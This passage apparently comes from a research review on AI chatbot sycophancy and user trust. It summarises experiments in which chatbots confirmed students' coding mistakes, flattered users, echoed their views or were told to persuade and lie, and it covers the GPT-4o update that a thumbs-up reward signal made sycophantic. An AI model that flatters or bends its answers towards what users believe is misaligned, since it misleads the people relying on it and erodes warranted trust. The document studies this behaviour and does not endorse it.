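If ratings do level off, companies have little to gain by making their chatbots more sycophantic, but they may lose a good deal by making them less so. That is a problem because a sycophantic chatbot can end up giving wrong answers when a user pushes for them. Naveed and Fain also tested each version with a simulated user who repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version still gave the correct answer at the end 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one only 9%. Yet people were about as satisfied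 with the most sycophantic version as with the ordinary one in the policy discussions, where they had no chance to see this weakness.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. If half of users wanted much more agreement and half wanted much less, an experiment could find no overall preference even though hardly anybody was happy with the middle. The split in the choice experiment suggests that tastes vary, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality can't suit everyone. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an ongoing MIT project to find out which level of agreement suits which user. The researchers suggest that an unconfident new employee might benefit from more encouragement than an experienced manager.

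The MIT researchers separate verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance in how a chatbot presents an answer, from numerical sycophancy, which is moving the answer itself towards what the user believes. Letting people choose how much reassurance they get seems reasonable, because they can judge whether they like it. They can't judge numerical sycophancy this way, because they would need to know the true answers. A user who picks the chatbot whose estimates always feel right may therefore be picking the least accurate one.

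## Do users notice sycophancy, and how do they react when they do?

Many people know that chatbots flatter users and agree too readily, but they often don't notice when a chatbot is agreeing with them. In one experiment, 17 of 24 students didn't notice that a chatbot was confirming their mistakes, although they did much worse with it than with one that corrected them. Among people who do notice, some test the chatbot or stop trusting it, while others value the support and protest when a company takes it away.

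### Debugging with a chatbot that never objects

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates to fix two short programs that trained machine-learning models, one to identify people with high incomes and the other to identify good wines. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each program. The students knew only the basics of machine learning, so they were likely to have some wrong ideas about what the mistakes were. Each student spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, working with a sycophantic chatbot on one and a corrective chatbot on the other. The researchers varied the order and didn't tell the students that the chatbots differed.

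Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. For each reply, a hidden model first used the student's question, a list of the planted mistakes and a list of common misconceptions to write notes on what the student seemed to believe and misunderstand. For example, if a student wrote that the income model couldn't be overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere) because it used only six features of each person, the hidden model would mark this as wrong in its notes. The chatbot then used the notes to answer the student.

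Bo and colleagues gave both chatbots notes listing the student's misconceptions. They told the sycophantic one to affirm the student's beliefs, suggest solutions that fitted them and never hint at a better answer. They didn't tell the corrective one whether to agree, and it tended to correct students simply because it had the notes. The researchers first tested both chatbots on 80 questions that contained misconceptions. An AI judge rated the sycophantic chatbot as more validating 90% of the time and the corrective one as more accurate 68% of the time. On 80 open questions without misconceptions, the two didn't differ significantly.

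The students then got these results:

| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot | Corrective chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the program (0% = unchanged, 100% = fully fixed) | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Share of working time spent over-relying on the chatbot | 47.4% | 3% |
| Beliefs that were wrong at the start | No significant improvement | Significant improvement |
| Ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment | No significant difference | No significant difference |

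The difference in improvement was about 45 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 17 to 72). Students' results varied widely, and some did worse at the end of the program than at the start.

Students relied on the sycophantic and corrective chatbots about equally often (p = 0.83). The over-reliance figures differ because the researchers counted over-reliance when a student made a wrong change on the chatbot's recommendation, and the sycophantic chatbot gave much more bad advice. The figures therefore don't mean that students were more careful with the corrective chatbot. In Lee and See's terms, students' trust had poor resolution, since a large drop in the quality of the advice barely changed how much they relied on the chatbot.

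To track misconceptions, Bo and colleagues asked students before and after each task how confident they were that 12 statements about the program were true or false. The corrective chatbot moved students' confidence in the right direction, especially on statements they were wrong about at first. But the number of correct beliefs students ended up with didn't differ significantly between the chatbots. Correction seems to have made students less sure of their mistaken beliefs without always reversing them.

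### What did the students notice?

After both tasks, the researchers asked students whether they had noticed any difference between the chatbots. Seven described one related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. Five noticed something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and 12, or half, noticed nothing. The paper's introduction gives the share who detected no difference as 71%, but that figure includes the five who noticed differences unrelated to sycophancy.

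Students sensed some of the consequences. They rated the corrective chatbot higher for helping them consider alternative ideas and thought their program had improved more with it, but they didn't rate it as significantly more helpful or reliable.

One reason may be that some users blamed themselves. A student who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own irrelevant or uninformed questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. People who explain bad results this way have no reason to trust the chatbot less.

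A chatbot can also lose trust when it rightly disagrees with a user. One student told the corrective chatbot that the income model wasn't overfitting, and the chatbot correctly replied that it was. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot's reliability low because they still believed it was wrong. Bo and colleagues classed this as under-reliance.

Experience with chatbots seems to have protected students from the effects of sycophancy without helping them notice it. Sycophancy lowered the accuracy of students' beliefs, weighted by confidence, by an estimated 22 points among less frequent users and 4 among frequent ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The evidence for that difference is modest (p is about 0.04, based on the published standard error). Frequent users weren't significantly more likely to notice the sycophancy, but only seven people noticed it, so the researchers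 could have detected only a very strong relationship.

### How much can 24 people tell us?

A sample of 24 was enough to establish that the sycophantic chatbot hurt performance, because the effect was large and each student tried both chatbots. But it doesn't give an accurate estimate of how many people notice sycophancy. The 95% confidence interval around the observed 29% (seven of 24) runs from about 15% to 49%, and all the participants were students aged 20 to 23 at one university.

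The similar ratings are also weak evidence that students trusted the chatbots equally. Bo and colleagues' experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3. When Cheng and colleagues had people discuss their own conflicts, approval raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations. Bo and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size in either direction.

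Several features of the design probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers encouraged students to state their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to confirm. The hidden notes made the corrective chatbot better at spotting misconceptions than an ordinary one would be. Two researchers, including the one who ran the experiment, judged which changes counted as over-reliance, and their expectations may have influenced their judgments.

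It is unclear whether the study's design made sycophancy easier or harder to notice. Students could compare two chatbots, which most people don't do in everyday use, but they used them on different programs and for only about 15 minutes each. Some first said they had noticed no difference, then described one when the interviewer asked them to think about it further.

Sycophancy that users don't notice may do less harm in other tasks. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones. They then revised them with feedback from one of the four AI versions tested in the policy discussions, which ranged from accuracy-first to openly sycophantic. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. Most adults can write a passable complaint without help, but the students needed someone to tell them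 their theory was wrong.

### How do people test a chatbot for sycophancy?

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* looks at people who did notice. The researchers searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT using 73 keywords and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025. Many users became suspicious because of the praise, as some of Sun and Wang's participants had. Others devised tests:

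- **Proposing bad ideas.** Someone building a startup gave ChatGPT business ideas they knew were weak, and it supported them all.
- **Posing as someone else.** Some users pretended to be another person to see whether the chatbot would still take their side.
- **Changing the slant.** Others asked the same question in different ways and found that the answer changed to suit the wording.
- **Comparing sources.** Users gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, used an older version of ChatGPT, or checked books and web searches.

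Changing the slant of a prompt is the best of these tests for sycophancy, because only the user's apparent opinion changes while the facts stay the same. A chatbot that supports a bad business idea may just be bad at evaluating business ideas. When two chatbots disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the user still has to work out which.

Some users wrote custom instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, which came up in about 8% of the discussions. Others switched to a different chatbot or stopped using AI for personal matters. One user had learned to skip the compliments. Skipping them saves time, but it doesn't help if the rest of the answer is also slanted towards what the user believes.

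The analysis classed about 1.3% of the discussions as describing a trust problem. One user complained that ChatGPT told them they were right whenever they objected, so they couldn't trust its evaluations. Another had been sure that a project would succeed, then realised that this confidence came from flattery. They gave up the project and wrote that they could no longer tell what was real, having lost confidence in their own judgement as well as in the chatbot.

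About 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 9.5% expressed negative ones. Some of the positive posts came from people dealing with trauma or isolation. One user who claimed to work in mental health praised GPT-4o for telling people that seeking help took courage. Whether that counts as sycophancy depends on whether the encouragement was justified.

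### Why forum posts can't tell us how common a reaction is

The researchers estimated these shares, including the 1.3%, by searching for words, and they describe them as approximate. The shares don't show that 1.3% of ChatGPT users distrust it because of sycophancy, or that more people like sycophancy than distrust it. The researchers measured positive and negative feelings with a standard list of emotional words, which can't reliably detect sarcasm or show what a feeling is about. Their search terms included "political", "letter" and "upset", so the collection probably contained many discussions unrelated to sycophancy. And someone who called ChatGPT a yes-man without mentioning trust might not have been counted as having a trust problem.

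Even a perfect count of forum posts could misrepresent users, because people who don't notice sycophancy have no reason to write about it, and those who feel strongly are more likely to post. Suppose 10,000 users notice that a chatbot is sycophantic, and 2,000 of them trust it less as a result. If one in 20 of those 2,000 post about it, and one in 200 of the other 8,000 do, the forum will contain 100 posts from people who lost trust and 40 from people who didn't. About 71% of the posts would come from people who lost trust, although only 20% of the users who noticed sycophancy did. With different posting habits, the forum could just as easily understate the loss of trust.

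The posts are more useful for identifying kinds of reaction. They show that some people notice sycophancy without being told about it, and that noticing it can lead to distrust, workarounds or gratitude.

### The ChatGPT update that users complained about

Many people had a chance to notice sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that had done well in its tests with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

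OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score responses for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

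OpenAI's own testers had trouble identifying the problem. Before the release, some said the model felt slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The testers were experienced staff who knew how the model was supposed to behave, and the company had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results from users.

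Users liked the update in trials but complained about it within days. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy one flattering answer but notice the pattern by the twentieth. It is also possible that only a small share of users complained. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even one in 10,000 would have been 50,000 people. Most users may have liked the update or not noticed it.

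People may also have noticed the sycophancy because the model changed suddenly. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, but regular users could compare the new answers with the ones they were used to, which someone who started using ChatGPT that weekend couldn't do.

### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

OpenAI faced the opposite complaint in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored GPT-4o within days. Many of the protesters valued the warmth that others had found excessive, though they were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn.

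*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the backlash over GPT-4o's removal. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person called the model "continuity, trust, and healing". Another warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that removing it was a good way to lose users' trust forever. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely to mention users' rights (28% against 15%), so some of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the change.

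In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. An AI model sorted them by subject and by the reasons people gave. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% mentioned what Wu calls trust and relational continuity, more than any other category. But that category also covers emotional support and a sense of safety, so it is weak evidence of whether people thought GPT-4o was accurate. The most common subject was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, at 15.3% of the posts that Wu could classify.

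The protesters seem to have trusted GPT-4o as a companion while losing trust in OpenAI. They lost trust partly because the company confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had chosen. A company that makes its chatbot less sycophantic may therefore lose some users' trust even if the new model is more trustworthy.

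These studies have the same limitations as the Reddit analysis, and Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Neither study examined whether the protesters considered GPT-4o sycophantic. Some may have noticed the sycophancy and not minded, while others may have thought the praise was deserved. We also don't know whether any of them had complained about the April update.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would again withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were rebelling again, partly because the newer model seemed cold. Wu's count of posts peaked around the February retirement, but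 this time OpenAI went ahead with it.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still use GPT-4o through the company's API. But Wu notes that OpenAI removed the version based on ChatGPT's own GPT-4o from the API on 17 February. The most recent version left was from November 2024, so protesters could not use the API to get the same model back.

The 0.1% figure suggests that the protesters were a small minority, though people had to select GPT-4o deliberately, and many users never change a default. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, 0.1% of weekly users would still have been 500,000 people.

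### Would you notice it in an answer that favours you?

It is easier to recognise that a chatbot is generally sycophantic than to recognise that it is wrong to agree with you in a particular case. People can do the first quite well when they are reading someone else's conversation. In two of the studies by Rehani and colleagues, readers rated the sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than the challenging ones. But the two kinds of chatbot were very different, and the readers had no stake in whether the user was right.

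The students in the debugging experiment show how little general awareness may help. When the interviewer asked about everyday chatbots, 12 of the 24 described them giving inconsistent answers in an attempt to agree. The participant numbers in Bo and colleagues' paper let us check whether the same students had noticed it in the experiment:

| | Noticed sycophancy in the experiment | Did not notice |
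|---|---|---|
| **Described it in everyday chatbots** | 4 | 8 |
| **Did not describe it** | 3 | 9 |

Two-thirds of the students who knew about sycophancy failed to spot it in a chatbot they had just used. Awareness clearly wasn't enough for most of them, though the sample is too small to show that it makes no difference. One of the four who did notice said that wrong information is easy to identify in a field you know well, but that they couldn't really tell in this task.

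Users can tell that a chatbot is agreeing too much only if they doubt the idea it is agreeing with. The Reddit user with the startup got around this problem by proposing ideas they already knew were bad. A user can learn from this test that ChatGPT is too agreeable, but not whether it is right to praise an idea they believe in.

Users can trust all of a sycophantic chatbot's agreement less, without working out which cases are undeserved. Suppose a user's suggestions are right 70% of the time, and a chatbot confirms 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Its agreement should raise the user's confidence only from 70% to about 79%.

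The chatbot's objections are much more informative than its praise. It will dispute about 16 of every 100 suggestions, and 12 of those are wrong, so an objection should lower the user's confidence in a suggestion from 70% to about 23%. A user who discounts objections as heavily as praise would lose the chatbot's most useful feedback.

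## Can users judge a chatbot's reliability without seeing the right answers?

Suppose a user answers questions with two options and gets 60% of them right. An honest chatbot is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the user's. It agrees with the user on 58% of questions, because both are right on 54% (0.6 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 4% (0.4 × 0.1). A second chatbot always repeats the user's answer, so it is right only 60% of the time. A user who never sees the correct answers and judges by agreement will prefer the second chatbot, although seeing the answers would lead them to prefer the honest one.

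### How much can agreement reveal?

Users can reasonably judge a chatbot's reliability by how often it agrees with them if it forms its answers independently. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the general formula for agreement. If the user is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). As long as the user does better than chance, a more accurate adviser will agree with them more often.

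The difference in agreement is small for users who know little. A user who is right 60% of the time will agree with an honest chatbot on 52% of questions if the chatbot is right 60% of the time, and on 58% if it is right 90% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling the two chatbots apart by agreement, the user would need to ask each one roughly 1,100 questions, compared with about 30 if they saw the correct answers. Agreement works better for users who know more, though they have less need of the chatbot. A user who is right 90% of the time would agree with the same two chatbots on 58% and 82% of questions.

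Some of the experiments by Jaquiery and Yeung fit this pattern. In one, people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and were right 71% of the time. They chose between an adviser who was right 80% of the time and agreed with them on about 63% of judgements, and one who was right 60% of the time and agreed on about 54%. Without ever seeing a correct answer, people picked the more accurate adviser 57% of the time (95% confidence interval 52% to 61%). In a similar experiment about historical dates, people were right only 59% of the time, and the advisers' agreement rates differed by less than four percentage points. Without seeing the answers, they picked the more accurate adviser 45% of the time (33% to 57%), which is no better than chance. Others who saw the correct dates picked the more accurate adviser 67% of the time. The dates experiment also gave people less practice with each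 adviser, which may partly explain why its results differed from those of the dots experiment.

Users can get more out of agreement by taking their own confidence into account. Suppose the user in the opening example is sure of a quarter of their answers, and right about 90% of those, but is guessing on the rest. The chatbots would then agree with them at these rates:

| Chatbot | When the user is sure | When the user is guessing | Overall |
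|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 82% | 50% | 58% |
| Echoing | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The clue is in the middle column, because an independent adviser should often disagree with a guess, and one that never does is probably copying it. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that some of their participants may have become suspicious for this reason. This could also explain how Carro's participants judged a chatbot unreliable without seeing the correct answers.

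But people don't use this clue consistently. In one experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people do the dots task with four virtual advisers. Two were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%. Within each pair, one adviser agreed with the participant about 80% of the time and the other about 60%. The inaccurate, agreeable adviser agreed with about 79% of people's right answers and 83% of their wrong ones, so its agreement was very slight evidence that they were wrong.

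People who heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong trusted the accurate advisers more. People who heard no tone trusted the agreeable advisers more (p < 0.001). Their ratings showed no effect of accuracy, although they changed their answers somewhat more in response to accurate advisers than to inaccurate ones (p = 0.05). People who heard the tone still rated agreeable advisers slightly higher than equally accurate ones that agreed less often (p = 0.02).

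### Can people judge a chatbot by its arguments?

The virtual advisers only named an answer, whereas a chatbot can explain itself, and a bad explanation might give it away. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Their first, described earlier, had students discuss five questions with a language model that had been right in all of the first four conversations, in two of them, or in none. These were the main changes in the other three experiments:

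- The second experiment was the same, except that students never saw the correct answers.
- The third randomly assigned students to see the answers or not. It also replaced the conversation with a one-line hint for half of them.
- The fourth compared a language model with human advisers, and everyone saw the answers.

In all four experiments, the researchers assigned the positions that the advisers argued for. They told the language models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie. In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often it changed the participant's mind. The table shows these rates for conversations.

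| Experiment | Saw correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before | p-value, best record against worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | 0.005 |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% | 0.86 |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% | < 0.001 |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% | 0.35 |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested | < 0.001 |
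| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested | 0.50 |

When the adviser was a language model, its record made a significant difference whenever people saw the correct answers, but not otherwise. In the first experiment, only the advisers with the best and worst records differed significantly from each other on this measure.

The third experiment is the best test of feedback because it randomly assigned students to see the right answers or not. With feedback, the model that had always been right persuaded 67% of students and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded 48% and the consistently right one 38%. That last comparison included about 100 students, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from 30 points in favour of the wrong model to 10 points in favour of the right one, so it doesn't show that people prefer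 bad advice. But the effect of the model's record was significantly larger with feedback than without it (p < 0.001).

The persuasion rates in the third experiment are lower because students were more confident in their answer to the last question. In the first two experiments, the researchers chose a question that the student was unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%. In the third, they chose the correct answer that the student was most confident in, at 95% on average, and had the model argue against it. So the 67% who followed the model with the perfect record gave up a right answer for a wrong one. It was reasonable to trust a model that had been right four times out of four, but they couldn't have known from its record that the next answer would be wrong.

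### Why didn't people learn from bad arguments?

Students who never saw the correct answers resisted many false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the model persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one. Yet in the fifth conversation, students who had heard four arguments for false answers were as easy to persuade as students who had heard four arguments for true ones.

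Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The evidence for this is mixed. The gap between true and false claims grew over the four conversations, which could mean that students were starting to distrust the inaccurate model. If so, one would expect some sign of distrust in the fifth conversation.

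Students' opinions of the model changed more than their behaviour did. At the end of the second experiment, they rated from 1 to 7 how often the model had been wrong, giving the accurate model 3.0 and the consistently wrong one 4.0. So they had noticed some difference, even without feedback. But they weren't significantly less inclined to follow the inaccurate model's advice in real life, and it changed their minds just as often.

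In the first experiment, even students who knew that the model was consistently wrong couldn't tell why. They thought it about equally likely that the model was making honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. Similarly, a user who mistakes a sycophantic answer for an ordinary error may not know to watch for sycophancy the next time they reveal what they think.

Conversation seems to have done little to help students learn which models to trust, since they also learned this from one-line hints that only named an answer as correct. When students saw the real answers afterwards, hints from a model with a perfect record persuaded 25% of them, and hints from one that had always been wrong persuaded 6%. Without this feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversations were much more persuasive than hints overall (42% against 17%), but students seem to have learned how reliable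 a model was from the results rather than from the quality of its reasoning.

Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but being sure of a correct answer did protect people. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a model arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 points over one arguing for a falsehood when people were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point when they were 50% confident. People usually ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, which is where they are worst at telling good arguments from bad.

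### What these experiments leave out

None of the advisers echoed the user. Each one agreed with the participant in half of the first four conversations, so agreement didn't help people tell which advisers were reliable. Jones and colleagues did this deliberately, and it may explain why their students learned less without feedback than some of the people in the dots experiments. These experiments also measured reliance by whether advisers talked people out of right answers, which an echoing chatbot would never do.

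The results therefore bear on sycophancy only indirectly. They suggest that people can't reliably spot a bad adviser from its arguments when its agreement with them is unrelated to its accuracy. With a chatbot that echoes users, agreement would make it seem more reliable than it is, as in the opening example, which could make it even harder to judge. But users might realize it is unreliable if it readily endorses a wild guess.

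The experiments probably also understate how carefully people check advice that matters to them. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and most were psychology students. Five short conversations are too few to show whether an adviser that started badly could regain people's trust.

Still, the feedback in these experiments was unusually good, because the correct answer was unambiguous and appeared right after the conversation. Jones and colleagues point out that people who follow a chatbot's advice about diet, money or a career may wait months for a result, which will also depend on many other things. A disagreement about history or a quarrel between friends may never have a clear answer.

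### Trust that starts high

People trusted the language model from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved itself. In the fourth experiment, when the model disagreed with people in the first conversation, before it had any record, it changed their minds 83% of the time. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which isn't a significant increase (p = 0.22). When the model was wrong in half of the conversations, the figure ended at 55%. In the first experiment, the success rate of the model that was always wrong fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth.

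A good record may add some trust. The comparison between 83% and 90% is a little unfair, because most of the first claims were true and half of the last ones were false. Among conversations with an equal mix of true and false claims, the model's success rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04). But trust started so high that it had little room to grow. In these experiments, reliance fell only when people saw evidence of errors, and someone who never sees the correct answers has little reason to revise their first impression.

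People also followed language models more than they followed other people. Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, including those where the adviser agreed with them, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was a language model and 65% when it was a human (p < 0.001). In the last conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, the published results imply rates of about 71% and 48%.

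The models were probably more persuasive because they argued better. Their messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and much more likely to use mathematics. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend an assigned answer whether or not they understood it. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the models. The result might be different with human experts. Greater faith in AI as such doesn't seem to explain the difference. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor". About half the people with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they were no easier to persuade than the rest.

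### Flattery and persuasion

Jones and colleagues also had a language model label 3,563 conversations for 14 features, such as appeals to authority, analogies and flattery, to see which were associated with successful persuasion. Flattery had the strongest association. With the other features held constant, it multiplied the odds of success by 1.83, which would raise a 70% success rate to about 81%.

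Persuasion might instead lead to flattery, since a model may compliment people who are already starting to agree. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message and accounted for what the participant had written before it. Flattery was then the only feature that predicted success, and the odds of success were 2.49 times as high when the message contained it. This makes it more likely that flattery helps to persuade people, but only an experiment that added flattery at random could establish that.

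Rehani and colleagues found that flattery was associated with lower trust, but their readers were judging flattery aimed at somebody else. Another difference is that the odds Jones and colleagues report come from conversations in which the model argued against the participant's answer, so its compliments softened a disagreement.

### Misleading people with true examples

A chatbot can also mislead a user without making a false statement, by choosing examples that fit what the user already believes. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that this would mislead even a perfectly rational person who didn't know how the chatbot chose its examples.

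The argument uses Bayes' rule, which specifies how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose someone is trying to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers between 2 and 20, and knows that 2-4-6 fits. They think there is a 70% chance that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and a 30% chance that it is "any three even numbers". The second rule is correct. They tell the chatbot their favourite theory and ask for another example.

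Only eight sequences fit the narrow rule, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20, while 1,000 fit the broad one. A sycophantic chatbot picks one of the eight, say 8-10-12, but the user assumes it picked at random from all the sequences that fit the true rule. If so, 8-10-12 had a 1 in 8 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one. The user multiplies each chance by how likely they thought the rule was, which gives 0.7 ÷ 8 for the narrow rule and 0.3 ÷ 1,000 for the broad one. Their confidence in the narrow rule, which is wrong, therefore rises from 70% to 99.7%. An unbiased chatbot would almost certainly have shown them a sequence such as 14-4-10, which would have disproved the narrow rule.

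Suppose 1,000 people have the same starting beliefs, and 700 name the narrow rule while 300 name the broad one. If each person gets an example chosen to fit their own theory, about 700 will still believe the narrow rule and 300 the broad one, but nearly all of them will now be certain. Batista and Griffiths prove that when people name theories in proportion to how likely they think them, and the chatbot picks examples to match, the average belief in each theory stays exactly the same, so people get no closer to the truth even as they become more certain.

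The user mistakenly treats the examples as independent evidence. People make the same mistake when they judge a chatbot that echoes their views by how often it agrees with them. They can do this without wishful thinking or any desire for praise.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they named a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the chatbot, four of which are in the table.

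| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the person's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The fifth version's instructions were to validate people's thinking enthusiastically, but they did not specify which sequences to show. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule.

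People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as those who used the ordinary chatbot (p < 0.001). The people who saw random sequences also lost most of their confidence, and most were right to be unsure, since about 70% hadn't found the rule. People who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident, although 94% of them were wrong.

Sequences chosen to break people's rules did not lead to significantly more discoveries than sequences chosen to fit them (p = 0.14), though they had a large effect on confidence (p < 0.001). Disproving a theory may not help much if the new sequence suggests another theory that is also too narrow. For example, someone who gives up "going up by two" after seeing 2-8-14 might switch to "going up by equal steps".

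Batista and Griffiths conclude that the ordinary chatbot behaved like the one instructed to confirm people's rules. The two groups' discovery rates, 8.4% and 5.9%, were statistically equivalent, but only under a generous test that allowed a gap of almost 12 points. The groups' similar changes in confidence are better evidence for the conclusion. Even so, sycophancy may not explain the ordinary chatbot's behavior. It might have treated a stated theory as a request to check it, or continued the pattern in the conversation.

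People who saw random sequences were also more likely to drop out before the end. That could have inflated their success rate if the people who left were the ones who were stuck. But even if one in five had left without finding the rule, the group's success rate would have been about 24%.

The experiment measured people's confidence in their own theories, not their trust in the chatbot, but it matters for trust because checking the chatbot's answers would not have revealed the problem. Every sequence from the confirming chatbot fit the true rule, so a user who verified each one would have found no errors and might reasonably have concluded that the chatbot was reliable. To discover the problem, the user would have needed to see the rule itself or think about which examples were missing.

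### Can trust go out of date?

Checking a chatbot against correct answers shows only how reliable it was at the time, because a model can become more likely to agree with a user as it gathers information about them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, and each student sent about 90 queries. They then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

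Each model answered without context, with a student's past conversations, and with a short memory profile of the student. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without context and how many percentage points that rate changed when context was added.

| Model | No context | With memory profile | With past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
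| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and that instruction may have mattered more than anything in the profiles. A longer context can also increase sycophancy by itself. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student, sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. All five models date from 2025, and the newest, GPT-5.1, didn't become significantly more sycophantic, so newer models may not share the problem.

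Students rated how closely each political explanation reflected their own views. Here, by contrast, context increased the match only when the model had correctly inferred those views.

An increase as large as Gemini's would make the chatbot's approval much less informative. Suppose a user is in the wrong in half of the conflicts they describe, and the chatbot always approves when they are in the right. If it also approves 30% of the time when they are in the wrong, there is a 77% chance that they behaved well when it approves. If that rate rises to 75%, the chance falls to 57%, little better than the 50% they would assume without asking. A user who tested the chatbot in the first week and found that it did criticise them would be relying on an outdated result.

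In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns users that models' behaviour "can change as you interact with them over time". The study compared replies with and without context and didn't track the change from week to week, so it can't show how quickly a user's first impression would go out of date. Such a change would also be hard to notice, because the only sign would be a lack of criticism. Jain and colleagues didn't measure trust, but the experiments on personal conflicts suggest that users might trust the chatbot more as it criticised them less.

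## What do people do after they catch a wrong answer?

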